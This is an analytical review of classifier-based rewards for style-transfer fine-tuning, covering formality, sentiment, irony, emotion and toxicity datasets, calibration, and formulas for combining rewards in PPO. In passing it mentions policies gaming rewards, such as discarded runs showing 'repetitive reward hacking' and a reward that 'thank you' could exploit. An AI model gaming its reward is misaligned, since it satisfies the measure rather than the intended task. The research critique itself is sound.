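The classifier's training labels largely reflect the same cues, so it is not exactly making a mistake. GYAFC's annotators had to make informal sentences more formal, which often meant just tidying them up. Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, found that a conventional classifier labelled 91.1% of GYAFC's formal sentences as formal. When they had GPT-4o apply stricter criteria to a sample of 1,000, only 98 passed. Their definition is demanding. They count hedging, passive constructions and nouns in place of verbs as signs of formality, and they treat "Blue is my favorite color" as too personal for an official statement. But human raters had also given GYAFC's formal rewrites an average of only 0.38 on a scale from −3 to 3. A reward built on these labels will probably teach a model to write little more than clean, neutral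 English.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on different datasets. Its F1 score for making sentences formal was 0.06 after training on GYAFC and 0.88 after training on their own dataset, which adds a "casual" level between informal and formal. Training on sentences that GPT-4o had rewritten as formal in one step gave 0.83, so better target sentences explain most of the gain. Researchers still often use GYAFC labels to measure formality. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), for example, uses an off-the-shelf classifier fine-tuned on them.

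### Other rewards that protect meaning

Gong and colleagues trained without paired sentences, so they had no human rewrites to compare with the output. Their reward was the sum of the style score, half of a meaning score and half of a fluency score. The meaning score was the negative of word mover's distance, which measures how far the words of one sentence must move to become the words of the other, in a space where similar words lie close together. The fluency score was the output's log probability under a language model of the target style. Both scores were averages per word.

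These scores apply only to complete sentences. To reward single words, the program finished each partial sentence several times and averaged the scores. If three sentences beginning with "The" score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, "The" has a value of 0.4. The reward for the next word is how much it raises or lowers that value.

The classifier was updated during training because a frozen one had failed to push the outputs far enough into the target style. It also learned to separate human sentences in the target style from the model's own. This should reduce the reward for any trick the model starts to repeat. However, the model's good rewrites also serve as negative examples, so the score comes to measure how human a sentence looks as well as how formal it is. The meaning score still did not prevent omissions. For example, advice to "take a deep breathe and ask him" became "go to ask him".

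Sancheti and colleagues had paired sentences and put the classifier's output directly into the loss:

loss = L_supervised + 0.125 L_BLEU + L_style

When the target style is formal, L_style is −log s, where s is the classifier's probability that the greedy output is formal. The paper does not explain how gradients pass through the discrete choice of words.

| Training, informal to formal | BLEU | Style accuracy |
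|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.263 | 77.4% |
| With style term | 0.240 | 80.1% |
| With BLEU term | 0.272 | 74.9% |
| With both at once | 0.259 | 77.2% |
| Style term first, then BLEU term | 0.286 | 72.3% |

The two reward terms nearly cancelled out when used together. Sancheti and colleagues chose the last version because it had the best combined score, although the classifier rated its output less formal than that of the model trained without rewards. The BLEU term clearly had an effect, unlike in Lai's experiment. Sancheti's recurrent network lacked BART's pretraining and so had more room to improve, but a sign error in Lai's code would also explain the difference.

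Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, reduced the conflict by giving different words different rewards. They used a classifier's attention scores, which indicate how much weight it gives each word, to find the words that carry style. They applied the style reward only to those words and the reward for matching the source only to the rest. Replacing "u" with "you" should then not lower the reward for matching the source. Goyal, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Style Transfer with Discriminative Feedback on Disjoint Corpus*, replaced the classifier with language models fine-tuned on each target style and rewarded text to which those models assigned high probability.

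Liu and May's method, STAMP, applies preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO, in repeated rounds. The policy is a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that has already learned from synthetic pairs. In each round it produces ten rewrites of every source sentence, and the program pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest. After training on these pairs, the new model writes the candidates for the next round. The reward is a product:

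R = style^α × meaning^β × fluency^γ

The style score comes from a RoBERTa classifier that Liu and May trained, the meaning score from the similarity of sentence embeddings, and the fluency score from a downloaded grammar classifier. The reward is the product of the three scores, which each lie between 0 and 1, so a rewrite that loses nearly all of the original meaning gets a reward close to zero however formal it is. In a weighted sum, a high style score could make up for the lost meaning.

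The product did not fully solve the problem. The preferred rewrite in a pair sometimes had a lower meaning score than the rejected one, and when this happened often, training made the rewrites less faithful to the original meaning. In each round, the program therefore counts these reversals for each of the three scores and adjusts the exponents to keep them in balance. This helped little on GYAFC. Liu and May attribute this to formality being an easier task, with more candidates that do well on all three scores.

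In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with PPO on readability and sentiment. The design of their readability reward would also suit formality. The reward peaks when the output is at the target level and falls off on either side, so the model gains nothing by overshooting. A formality reward of this kind could train a model to write a polite email without pushing every sentence towards legal prose. It would need a classifier trained on graded labels, and GYAFC has only two classes.

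### Classifiers and human raters

| Study | Classifier that judged style | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Separate LSTM | 100 outputs per task, own system only |
| Sancheti and colleagues | The reward classifier | 50 outputs, compared with other systems |
| Lai and colleagues | A TextCNN, apparently the reward classifier | None |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Separate fastText model | Compared with other systems and human rewrites |
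| Liu and May | The reward classifier, then a separate BERT | 165 outputs in other styles, none for formality |

Lai's GPT-2 with both rewards had a style accuracy of 92.3% on entertainment, compared with 87.0% for the human rewrites. Upadhyay's results suggest that this gap doesn't mean the model wrote more consistently in the target style than people did. Their separate classifier gave their system 98.9% and human rewrites 86.4%, but human raters gave the system 4.32 out of 5 for style and the human rewrites 4.65. A separate classifier is therefore not enough to evaluate style if it has learned from the same labels as the reward, because it may respond to the same cues.

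Human ratings of Gong's system differ widely between studies. Raters in the original study gave its informal-to-formal outputs 4.96 out of 6 for meaning and 5.33 for fluency. Upadhyay's raters gave it 1.75 out of 5 for meaning across both directions, and judged only 6% of its outputs good on style, meaning and fluency together. Upadhyay and colleagues were promoting a competing system, but Sancheti and colleagues also report that they could not get stable results from Gong's model on their data, so the method may be hard to reproduce.

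In Sancheti's study, the classifier scored the chosen model at 72.3% for formality and a Transformer baseline at 93.3%, but raters preferred the chosen model's style 81% of the time. The baseline often lost the original sentence's content (its BLEU was only 0.125), so raters may have found it hard to judge its output as a good formal version of the original.

STAMP's main results are scored by the same reward models it was trained on. With these, its combined score on GYAFC was 0.828, against 0.686 for STEER, the strongest rival. With three other scorers, the combined scores were 0.780 and 0.711, about half the original gap. STAMP still scored clearly higher on meaning, but STEER was now slightly ahead on style (0.929 to 0.922) and fluency. Some of STAMP's original lead was probably specific to the reward models used in its training.

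Making sentences formal may no longer require a style reward. With only a one-line instruction, GPT-3.5 had a style score of 0.975 on this task, compared with 0.963 for STAMP, although STAMP stayed closer to the source. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.368 when making sentences informal, perhaps because it kept standard capitals and punctuation.

The only human ratings of STAMP are for styles such as Shakespeare and tweets. On the rated outputs, STAMP scored 0.79 for style on the classifier, and GPT-3.5, prompted with five examples, scored 0.16. The raters, seven volunteers with expertise in language processing, picked the intended style 64% of the time for STAMP and 59% for GPT-3.5, which is not a significant difference. They also rated STAMP's text significantly less fluent. Liu and May attribute the style result to the difficulty of judging style without training, and they used the classifier's style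 scores instead of the raters' to calculate the overall human evaluation.

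## Five classifiers built on Llama 2 and how they compare with published results

In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained five classifiers on top of Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They used them to study generating text with several properties at once, such as an email that is both friendly and formal. They describe the classifiers' test scores as "comparable to those published in the original dataset papers".

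| Property | Classes | Dataset | Macro F1 | Result published with the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive, negative | SST-2 | 0.90 | 85.4% accuracy |
| Formality | formal, informal | GYAFC | 0.90 | no classification score |
| Irony | ironic, not ironic | SemEval-2018 | 0.78 | F1 of 0.705 on the ironic class |
| Emotion | anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise, neutral | GoEmotions | 0.53 | macro F1 of 0.64 |
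| Toxicity | toxic, non-toxic | Jigsaw | 0.80 | contest scored by ROC AUC |

The statement is fair for sentiment and, after some conversion, for irony, but it is probably wrong for emotion. Formality and toxicity have no published F1 score to compare with.

### How the classifiers read Llama 2

Llama 2 computes a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at every layer. The list at the last layer is the token's final hidden state, which the model normally uses to predict the next token. Pooling turns a text's hidden states into a single list, for example by averaging them. Each classifier takes this list as input and returns one logit per class.

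De Langis and colleagues built their own classifiers to compare reinforcement learning with PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), rather than to get better accuracy. PPLM is a 2020 method that steers a language model without changing its parameters. Before the model chooses each token, PPLM calculates a small change to the model's hidden states that would raise the classifier's score for the target class, and applies it. This works only if the classifier takes the model's own hidden states as input. PPLM cannot use a downloaded RoBERTa classifier to adjust Llama 2, because RoBERTa has different hidden states and splits text into different tokens. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, but they used the same five classifiers for both methods to keep the comparison fair.

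The paper does not specify the type of pooling, or whether training changed Llama 2's parameters or only those of the added classifier. PPLM works most naturally with an unchanged Llama 2 and a small classifier on top. If the classifiers were built this way, they could use only the information already in Llama 2's hidden states, which might explain why such a large model did not score higher.

The paper also does not specify which model's hidden states the classifiers used during reinforcement learning, referring only to the final hidden state "from the model". If this was the policy, each update changed the classifiers' input, so the same sentence could get a different score later in training. The F1 scores would then strictly apply only at the start. Using a frozen copy of Llama 2 would avoid this problem.

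### Sentiment: short excerpts from film reviews

SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from excerpts of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. A parser split the sentences into 215,154 distinct phrases, and three crowd workers rated each phrase on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive.

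An earlier version of the data used the reviewers' own verdicts as labels. Socher and colleagues show why this was unsatisfactory in a supplement to their paper. One excerpt, about a film that "feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine", was labeled positive because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. The new labels record how a reader perceives the excerpt itself, which is also what a reward for generated text should measure.

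The average variance of readers' ratings was 9.7, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 slider positions. Neighbouring labels, such as "positive" and "somewhat positive", are 4 positions apart. Disagreements of this size matter little for clearly favourable or hostile sentences but can change the class of a mild one. SST-2 avoids many of these doubtful cases by leaving out sentences with a neutral average, nearly a fifth of the total. The remaining sentences are split into 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative ones.

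The best model in the 2013 paper classified 85.4% of the test sentences correctly. De Langis and colleagues report macro F1 instead of accuracy, but when two classes are equally common, macro F1 cannot be higher than accuracy, so a macro F1 of 0.90 implies an accuracy of about 90% or more. The Llama 2 classifier is therefore better than the original model, but it is unremarkable by later standards. BERT-large, a 2018 model with about a twentieth of Llama 2's parameters, reached 94.9% accuracy on the same test set.

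Much of the task is recognising words. A simple statistical classifier that ignores word order got 81.8% of the test sentences right, and one that also counted pairs of words got 83.1%. Socher and colleagues therefore tested harder constructions separately. They negated 21 positive sentences, for example by changing "one of the most compelling variations" to "one of the least compelling variations". The word-pair classifier switched from positive to negative in only 19% of cases, compared with 71% for their best model. On 131 sentences of the form "X but Y", whose halves differ in sentiment, even the best model labelled all the relevant parts correctly only 41% of the time. Ordinary test sentences contain few such constructions, so the Llama 2 classifier's score of 0.90 is weak evidence of how well it handles them.

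The missing neutral class could also cause problems when the classifier is used as a reward. A quarter of the prompts that de Langis and colleagues used for evaluation came from Wikipedia, and a sentence about the location of a town has no sentiment. The classifier must still label it positive or negative, although its training data contained no neutral sentences.

### Formality: labels taken from rewrites

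GYAFC pairs informal sentences from Yahoo Answers with formal rewrites. A sentence's formality label depends only on which side of the pair it comes from, because nobody labelled the sentences individually.

Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, chose the informal sentences with an existing formality scorer trained on about 5,000 sentences rated by people. The scorer did poorly on the two subjects in GYAFC, where the Spearman rank correlation between its scores and human ratings was only 0.39 for entertainment and 0.38 for relationships. Crowd workers then wrote one formal version of each training sentence, and four experts checked their work. For the development and test sets, Rao and Tetreault used 85 workers with more experience.

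The pairs keep the two classes equally common in the training data, but many pairs differ mainly in punctuation, capitalisation and spelling. In an automatic count over the training set, 69% of the rewrites changed punctuation, 51% changed capitalisation and 61% replaced non-standard spellings such as "r" for "are". In a manual check of a small sample, 47% of the rewrites rephrased something.

Rao and Tetreault wrote a program that corrects capitals, expands contractions, replaces slang, masks swear words and removes repeated letters and punctuation. On a formality scale from −3 to 3, human raters gave the original entertainment sentences an average of −1.23, the program's output −0.59 and the human rewrites 0.38. So these mechanical corrections produced about 40% of the increase in formality that human rewriters achieved. A classifier trained on GYAFC may rely on such surface features even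 more than the raters did, because the features are easy to detect and appear in most pairs.

The dataset paper does not report an F1 score or accuracy for classifying sentences as formal or informal. Its closest result is the correlation with human ratings of a formality scorer that Rao and Tetreault retrained on 5,000 newly rated sentences per subject, which was 0.56 for entertainment and 0.51 for relationships. These figures measure how well the scorer orders sentences by formality, not how well it sorts them into two classes, so the claim of comparable results cannot be checked for GYAFC. As a rough guide, the small convolutional network in Lai's study assigned 87.0% of human rewrites on entertainment to the intended style, which suggests that 0.90 is an ordinary result for this dataset.

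Prompted large models can apply quite different standards. Under the strict criteria of Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o rejected most of the sentences labeled formal in GYAFC. This mostly reflects a different definition of formality, so it does not show that GPT-4o is the more accurate classifier.

De Langis and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked GPT-4 to complete texts in a given style. Their classifier labelled 96.9% of the formal completions as formal, but only 38.9% of the informal ones as informal. They suggest that GPT-4 and the classifier apply different standards of informality. Some of the classifier's scores also look plainly wrong. It gave an informality score of only 0.32 to a fine-tuned model's completion that reads "Just watched #TheDarkTower & it was AWESOME!!!!!", although GYAFC contains a very similar sentence on the informal side. The hashtag may have misled a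 classifier trained on Yahoo Answers, but one example isn't enough to establish the cause.

### Irony: tweets found by their hashtags

The irony data comes from a competition that Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste (2018) describe in *SemEval-2018 Task 3*. They collected 3,000 tweets with the hashtags #irony, #sarcasm or #not. Three linguistics students, all second-language speakers of English, each labelled a third of the tweets, so most tweets have a label from only one person. To check their consistency, all three labelled the same 100 tweets, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.72. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since about 80% of the tweets were ironic, a kappa of 0.72 means that two students would agree on roughly 91% of tweets.

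The students judged 2,396 tweets to be ironic and 604 not. To balance the classes, Van Hee and colleagues added 1,792 non-ironic tweets by the same users from the same period, none of which had contained an irony hashtag. Three quarters of the non-ironic tweets came from a different search than the ironic ones. A program that could detect only which search a tweet came from would be right 87% of the time if it labelled every tweet from the hashtag search as ironic and the rest as non-ironic, and no entry in the competition did that well. The organisers removed the hashtags, but the tweets from the two searches may still differ in other ways, and a classifier could learn those differences in addition to irony.

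Removing the hashtags also damaged some texts. One non-ironic example is "Had no sleep and have got school now #not happy". Without "#not", it ends in "now happy", which reads like sarcasm, but its label is still non-ironic.

In 72% of the ironic tweets, the literal words express the opposite of the writer's opinion, as in "I love waking up with migraines". Another 17% describe ironic situations, such as an event technology session with internet problems, and the remaining 11% are other forms of verbal irony. In a second task in the competition, teams had to identify the type of irony, and the best F1 scores were 0.70 for reversed opinions, 0.46 for situations and 0.23 for the rest. A reward based on this data will probably favour cheerful words about unpleasant events over subtler irony. Sentiment classifiers can also misclassify such sentences. In a 2014 competition, sentiment systems had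 F1 scores of up to 0.71 on ordinary tweets but only 0.29 to 0.57 on sarcastic ones.

The competition's F1 score covers only the ironic class, while the Llama 2 result is an average over both classes. For a fair comparison, one can reconstruct the confusion matrices from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The test set has 784 tweets, about 311 of them ironic.

| | Official winner, THU NGN | Best single submission, UCDCC |
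|---|---|---|
| Ironic, predicted ironic | 249 | 208 |
| Ironic, predicted non-ironic | 62 | 103 |
| Non-ironic, predicted ironic | 146 | 56 |
| Non-ironic, predicted non-ironic | 327 | 417 |
| F1, ironic class | 0.705 | 0.724 |
| F1, non-ironic class | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Macro F1 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The Llama 2 classifier's 0.78 is thus 0.05 higher than the official winner's score, not 0.07 as the published figures suggest. It equals the result of UCDCC, a much smaller recurrent network that used ready-made word vectors. UCDCC's score is somewhat flattering because each team could submit up to ten sets of predictions, and this was its best. Its last submission, which was the official one, had an F1 of only 0.526 on the ironic class. For irony, de Langis and colleagues are right that their result is comparable.

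Extra training data did not help the competitors. Some added existing irony collections, in one case training on 165,000 examples, but the best of these systems scored 0.622, about 0.10 below the best system that used only the official tweets. Van Hee and colleagues suspect that the extra tweets were labelled differently, often automatically from hashtags. The organisers also removed ambiguous tweets from the test set but not from the training data. A reward classifier's inputs are not filtered this way, and a policy can easily write something whose irony depends on missing context.

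### Emotion: a seven-class score below the original

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, had raters label 58,009 Reddit comments of 3 to 30 tokens with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. The 82 raters were native English speakers from India. Three of them read each comment and selected every emotion they thought the writer was expressing. If no two chose the same emotion, two more raters labeled the comment. The raters saw each comment without the surrounding discussion or the name of the forum.

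At least two raters agreed on a label in 94% of comments, but three or more agreed in only 31%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between pairs of ratings, was 0.75 for gratitude but 0.10 for grief, and below 0.5 for 25 of the 27 emotions. For training, Demszky and colleagues kept only labels that at least two raters had chosen, which removed 7% of the comments. This reduces noise but also removes many of the hard cases.

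Raters agreed most about emotions that have typical words. "Thanks" is strongly associated with gratitude and "lol" with amusement, while grief and nervousness have few such words. The BERT-base classifier that Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned on the data shows the same pattern, with an F1 of 0.86 for gratitude, 0.80 for amusement and 0 for grief. The score for grief is partly due to its rarity, since admiration is 30 times as common. A policy rewarded for gratitude could probably do well just by writing "thank you".

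The average F1 over all 28 labels was 0.46. De Langis and colleagues used seven classes, the six "basic" emotions of the psychologist Paul Ekman plus neutral. Demszky and colleagues tested the same scheme by merging related labels:

| Class | Labels it includes | BERT-base F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | anger, annoyance, disapproval | 0.57 |
| Disgust | disgust | 0.53 |
| Fear | fear, nervousness | 0.68 |
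| Joy | all positive emotions | 0.82 |
| Sadness | sadness, disappointment, embarrassment, grief, remorse | 0.59 |
| Surprise | surprise, confusion, curiosity, realization | 0.61 |
| Neutral | neutral | 0.66 |

The average is 0.64. The Llama 2 classifier scored 0.11 lower, at 0.53, although Llama 2 is more than 60 times as large as BERT-base. Its score only matches that of the weaker baseline in the GoEmotions paper, a recurrent network, on these seven classes. De Langis and colleagues may have compared their result with the 0.46 for all 28 labels, but predicting 28 labels is a much harder task.

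Another possible explanation is that the paper kept only the comments with one of the seven labels in the original data instead of merging all 28. "Joy" would then exclude gratitude, love and amusement. In the 28-label experiment, BERT-base's F1 scores for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral average 0.53, the same as the Llama 2 figure. This may be a coincidence, and the comparison would be imperfect even if this explanation is right, because BERT had to distinguish these labels from 21 others. The paper does not describe how it derived the seven classes, so the comparison with 0.64 assumes that it merged labels in the same way.

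The merged classes are broader than their names suggest. A puzzled question counts as surprise, and a plain disagreement counts as anger. "Not" and "don't" are the two words most strongly associated with disapproval, which belongs to the anger class. A policy rewarded for anger might therefore learn to write polite refusals.

Newer models do only slightly better on the full set of labels. *Emo Pillars* (2025) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on other emotion data before fine-tuning it, and reached an F1 of 0.55 on all 28 labels, 0.09 higher than the 2020 result. Part of the remaining error comes from the data, because a classifier can't reliably predict one correct answer when several are reasonable. *Emo Pillars* notes the low agreement between raters and cites an analysis which found that more of the labels fit a comment when its context is missing.

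### Toxicity: an unnamed dataset and a different metric

De Langis and colleagues refer to their toxicity data only as the "Jigsaw toxicity dataset". Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has released several such datasets. The best known comes from a 2018 competition on the website Kaggle. According to TensorFlow's dataset library, it contains comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, labelled for toxicity and for subtypes such as threats and insults. A later competition used about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a platform for reader comments that closed in 2017. Jigsaw paid for additional labelling by human raters, according to the competition's description, which is reproduced in the notebook *P3 ConversationsToxicityDetection*.

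Jigsaw described the weakness of such labels in the overview of its fourth competition, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*. It wrote that people have their own thresholds for toxicity and that comments are rarely easy to judge without context. A majority vote hides the disagreement by giving a comment that two out of three raters call toxic the same label as one that everybody finds vile. For this competition, raters instead saw two comments and chose the more toxic one, much as they would for a preference reward model.

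If de Langis and colleagues used the Wikipedia comments, there is no official F1 score for comparison. The competition scored entries by their average ROC AUC over six labels, according to the rules reproduced in the code repository *toxic comments classification*. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The winning entry's AUC was just under 0.99. An F1 of 0.80 doesn't show that a classifier is worse than that entry, because one classifier can easily have both a high AUC and a modest F1.

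Suppose that a classifier scores 10,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic:

| Classifier's score | Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 198 |
| Middle | 18 | 792 |
| Low | 2 | 8,910 |

A toxic comment with a high score ranks above 98% of the harmless comments and ties with the other 2%, so it wins 99% of comparisons. The same calculation gives 94% for toxic comments in the middle and 45% for those at the bottom. The AUC is

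0.80 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.97

If a high score counts as a prediction of "toxic", accuracy is 97.8% and recall is 80%. But only 80 of the 278 comments with a high score are toxic, so precision is 29% and the F1 for the toxic class is 0.42. The harmless class has an F1 of 0.99, which gives a macro F1 of 0.71.

The same classifier would have much higher F1 scores on a test set with more toxic comments. If 1,000 of the 10,000 comments were toxic and the percentages in each row stayed the same, the AUC would still be 0.97, but the F1 for the toxic class would be 0.81 and the macro F1 would be 0.89. A macro F1 of 0.80 could therefore come from an excellent classifier tested on data with few toxic comments or from a mediocre one tested on balanced data. Interpreting it would require knowing which dataset de Langis and colleagues used and what share of the test comments was toxic.

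AUC is in some ways a more relevant measure for a reward, because reinforcement learning depends on whether better texts get higher scores. It uses no threshold unless developers convert the scores to yes or no. But most of the comparisons behind a high AUC are easy ones, between an abusive comment and an ordinary one. Fine-tuning often involves comparing several similar continuations of the same prompt. A more useful test would measure how closely the classifier's ranking of such continuations matches human labels.

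### Correct labels with unreliable confidence

De Langis and colleagues also measured the calibration of the sentiment and formality classifiers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The ECE was 0.133 for sentiment and 0.267 for formality.

An ECE of 0.27 is surprising for a formality classifier with a macro F1 of 0.90. If about 90% of its predictions are correct, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.10 to the error, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. The rest, about 0.17, must come from underconfidence. For example, a classifier that was right 90% of the time but always reported 63% confidence would have an ECE of 0.27. The published examples are consistent with this. The paper prints sentiment and formality scores for the target styles next to 20 completions,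 and all are below 0.8, even for text as clearly positive as the "AWESOME" tweet. Alternatively, de Langis and colleagues may have measured ECE on other texts, where the classifier was much less accurate than on GYAFC.

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence by dividing all its logits by a constant. A constant below 1 makes an underconfident classifier more confident without affecting its F1. This reduced the calibration error to 0.016 for sentiment but only to 0.111 for formality. A single constant shifts the confidence of all the scores in the same direction, so it cannot correct a classifier that is underconfident on some kinds of sentence and overconfident on others.

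De Langis and colleagues focused their training experiments on sentiment and formality because those classifiers had the highest F1 scores. That makes sense for sentiment, but F1 scores from different datasets are a poor guide to which reward will work best. Random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two equally common classes and about 0.14 with seven, so the emotion classifier's 0.53 is better than it looks. Capitals and punctuation often reveal the formality label, which explains much of that classifier's 0.90.

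## Training Llama 2 on combinations of those classifiers

Feedback to a colleague may need to be both formal and positive. De Langis and colleagues used their classifiers to fine-tune Llama 2 for such combinations of styles. Each classifier returns its own score, but PPO uses a single reward, so they compared five formulas for merging the scores. When the target was negative, informal text, 38.5% of outputs met it with one formula and 60.25% with another.

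### Five ways to combine two scores

When the reward combines two styles, one may be much easier to learn than the other. Llama 2, for example, already writes informally more than half the time. If it is trained to write informal, negative text and the reward is a plain sum of the two classifiers' scores, the model can raise the reward by becoming even more informal while its text stays as positive as before. It then rarely produces the negative texts from which it could learn to be negative.

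The logit formula averages the classifiers' logits for their target classes, and the softmax formula averages their softmax scores. The calibrated formula first applies temperature scaling to each classifier's logits. In the binarised formula, a classifier contributes 1 if its softmax score for the target class is at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise. Dynamic weighting gives more weight to the style on which the text scores worse. Equations 3 and 7 in the paper define this weighting in incompatible ways.

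The table applies these formulas to three texts. The column headings show the softmax scores for the two target styles. The logit row assumes each classifier's two logits are equal and opposite, and the calibrated row uses a temperature of 0.5, which suits an underconfident classifier.

| Formula | Borderline text (0.9, 0.6) | Confident text (0.99, 0.99) | Lopsided text (0.99, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
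| Logits | 0.65 | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| Softmax | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Calibrated softmax | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Binarised | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dynamic, equation 3 | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.79 |
| Dynamic, equation 7 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

Only the logit formula scores the lopsided text higher than the borderline one. Logits have no upper limit, so extreme confidence about one style can make up for failure on the other. The binarised formula gives the borderline and confident texts the same reward, so the policy gets no extra reward for exaggerating a style that the classifier already recognises.

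The paper is also inconsistent on two smaller points. It defines the first four rewards as sums in one place and as averages in another. With two classifiers, the sum is twice the average, so using the sum has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β. The equation for the calibrated reward adds up the rescaled logits without a softmax, but the paper calls the method "Cal. Softmax" in its results. Without the softmax, the calibrated reward would be the logit reward with a different weight for each classifier.

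### Two versions of dynamic weighting

The weights come from the gradient of each classifier's cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the softmax score for the target class. For a classifier with two classes, the gradient with respect to the logits is (p − 1, 1 − p), and its length is √2 × (1 − p). Dividing each length by the sum of the lengths cancels the √2:

weight of classifier i = (1 − p_i) / sum of (1 − p_j) over all classifiers

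For the borderline text, 1 − p is 0.1 for one style and 0.4 for the other, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. (With seven emotion classes, the length also depends on how the classifier spreads the remaining probability over the other six.)

Equation 3 multiplies each weight by 1 − p and makes the result negative if p is 0.5 or less. The borderline text gets a reward of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34. The confident text, which has equal weights, gets only 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01, even though it is the better text.

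Equation 7 instead multiplies each weight by the classifier's output. That output is probably p, because the appendix calls the method "GradWt Softmax". If so, the borderline text gets a reward of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, and the confidently classified one gets 0.99.

When all the scores are above 0.5, the two rewards add up to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Equation 3 gives its highest reward just above the threshold. For example, the reward is 0.49 when both scores are 0.51, but −0.51 when both are 0.49. Training on it would push scores over the threshold and then favor keeping them close to it.

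Equation 7 better fits the stated aim of balancing the styles, but it can lower the reward when a score rises. If the borderline text's higher score rises from 0.9 to 0.99, its reward falls from 0.66 to 0.61, because more of the weight shifts to the weaker style. Equation 3 is probably not a typo, since the same expression appears in the paper's overview of the methods. The paper links to the code for the experiments, which should settle which formula the program used.

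Dynamic weighting uses a fixed formula under either equation, so the same scores earn the same reward throughout training. Other methods adjust the weights during training. *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (Min, Perez-Rosas and colleagues) used bandit algorithms, which try different options and increasingly favour those that work. The model learned to write counsellors' replies that were fluent and coherent and reflected what the client had said. *DRBO* (2025) measures performance on each metric and shifts weight to the weakest ones, and Liu and May readjust the exponents in their product of scores every round.

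### The training runs

De Langis and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO, using Hugging Face's TRL library. To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. They adjusted β during training with an adaptive controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues had used. They tried starting values between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because larger divergences tended to come with repetitive reward hacking.

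That is a loose limit. At 20 nats, the policy is typically about 500 million times as likely as the reference model to produce a text sampled from the policy. The paper does not report each final model's divergence, so one formula may have scored higher than another partly because its policy had moved further from the reference model.

Each prompt consisted of the first four words of a tweet, a film review or a Wikipedia article, such as "One of the most". For evaluation, the team used 2,000 prompts, 500 from each of four sources (two collections of tweets, Rotten Tomatoes and Wikipedia). It then used the reward classifiers to count how many completions had the target styles.

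### Results for negative text

These are the results for text that should be both negative and informal:

| Reward | Negative | Informal | Both | Perplexity | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 41.1% | 58.1% | 34.1% | not given | not given |
| Softmax | 45.55% | 59.30% | 38.50% | 76.63 | 0.280 |
| Calibrated softmax | 45.85% | 66.05% | 19.04% | 73.48 | 0.297 |
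| Logits | 56.30% | 74.45% | 52.65% | 98.86 | 0.165 |
| Binarised | 62.00% | 76.00% | 56.80% | 32.34 | 0.280 |
| Dynamic weighting | 65.90% | 76.70% | 60.25% | 31.46 | 0.167 |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing. Without a value for the original Llama 2, it is unclear how much fluency even the best of these models lost.

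The 19.04% for the calibrated reward is probably a misprint. A share of 2,000 outputs must be a multiple of 0.05%, as all the other percentages for trained models are. The figure would also mean that this model combined the two styles far less often than the original Llama 2, although it produced each of them more often.

The softmax reward barely worked. De Langis and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the classifiers were poorly calibrated, but correcting the calibration helped little. Temperature scaling removed nearly all the sentiment classifier's calibration error, yet the share of negative outputs rose by only 0.3 points. Informality rose by almost 7 points, although the formality classifier remained poorly calibrated.

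The size of the reward may be a better explanation. In the optimal-policy formula, a text's probability depends on its reward divided by β. The softmax scores that the paper prints for sample outputs mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.75, so two texts would typically differ in reward by at most 0.45. With β at 0.2, that difference changes their relative probability by a factor of about 9. The binarised reward can differ by 2, which gives a factor of about 22,000. The team searched the same range of starting values for β with every formula, which put the softmax reward at a disadvantage. The adaptive controller may have partly offset this by lowering β during training. A fairer test would have tried much smaller starting values for the softmax reward.

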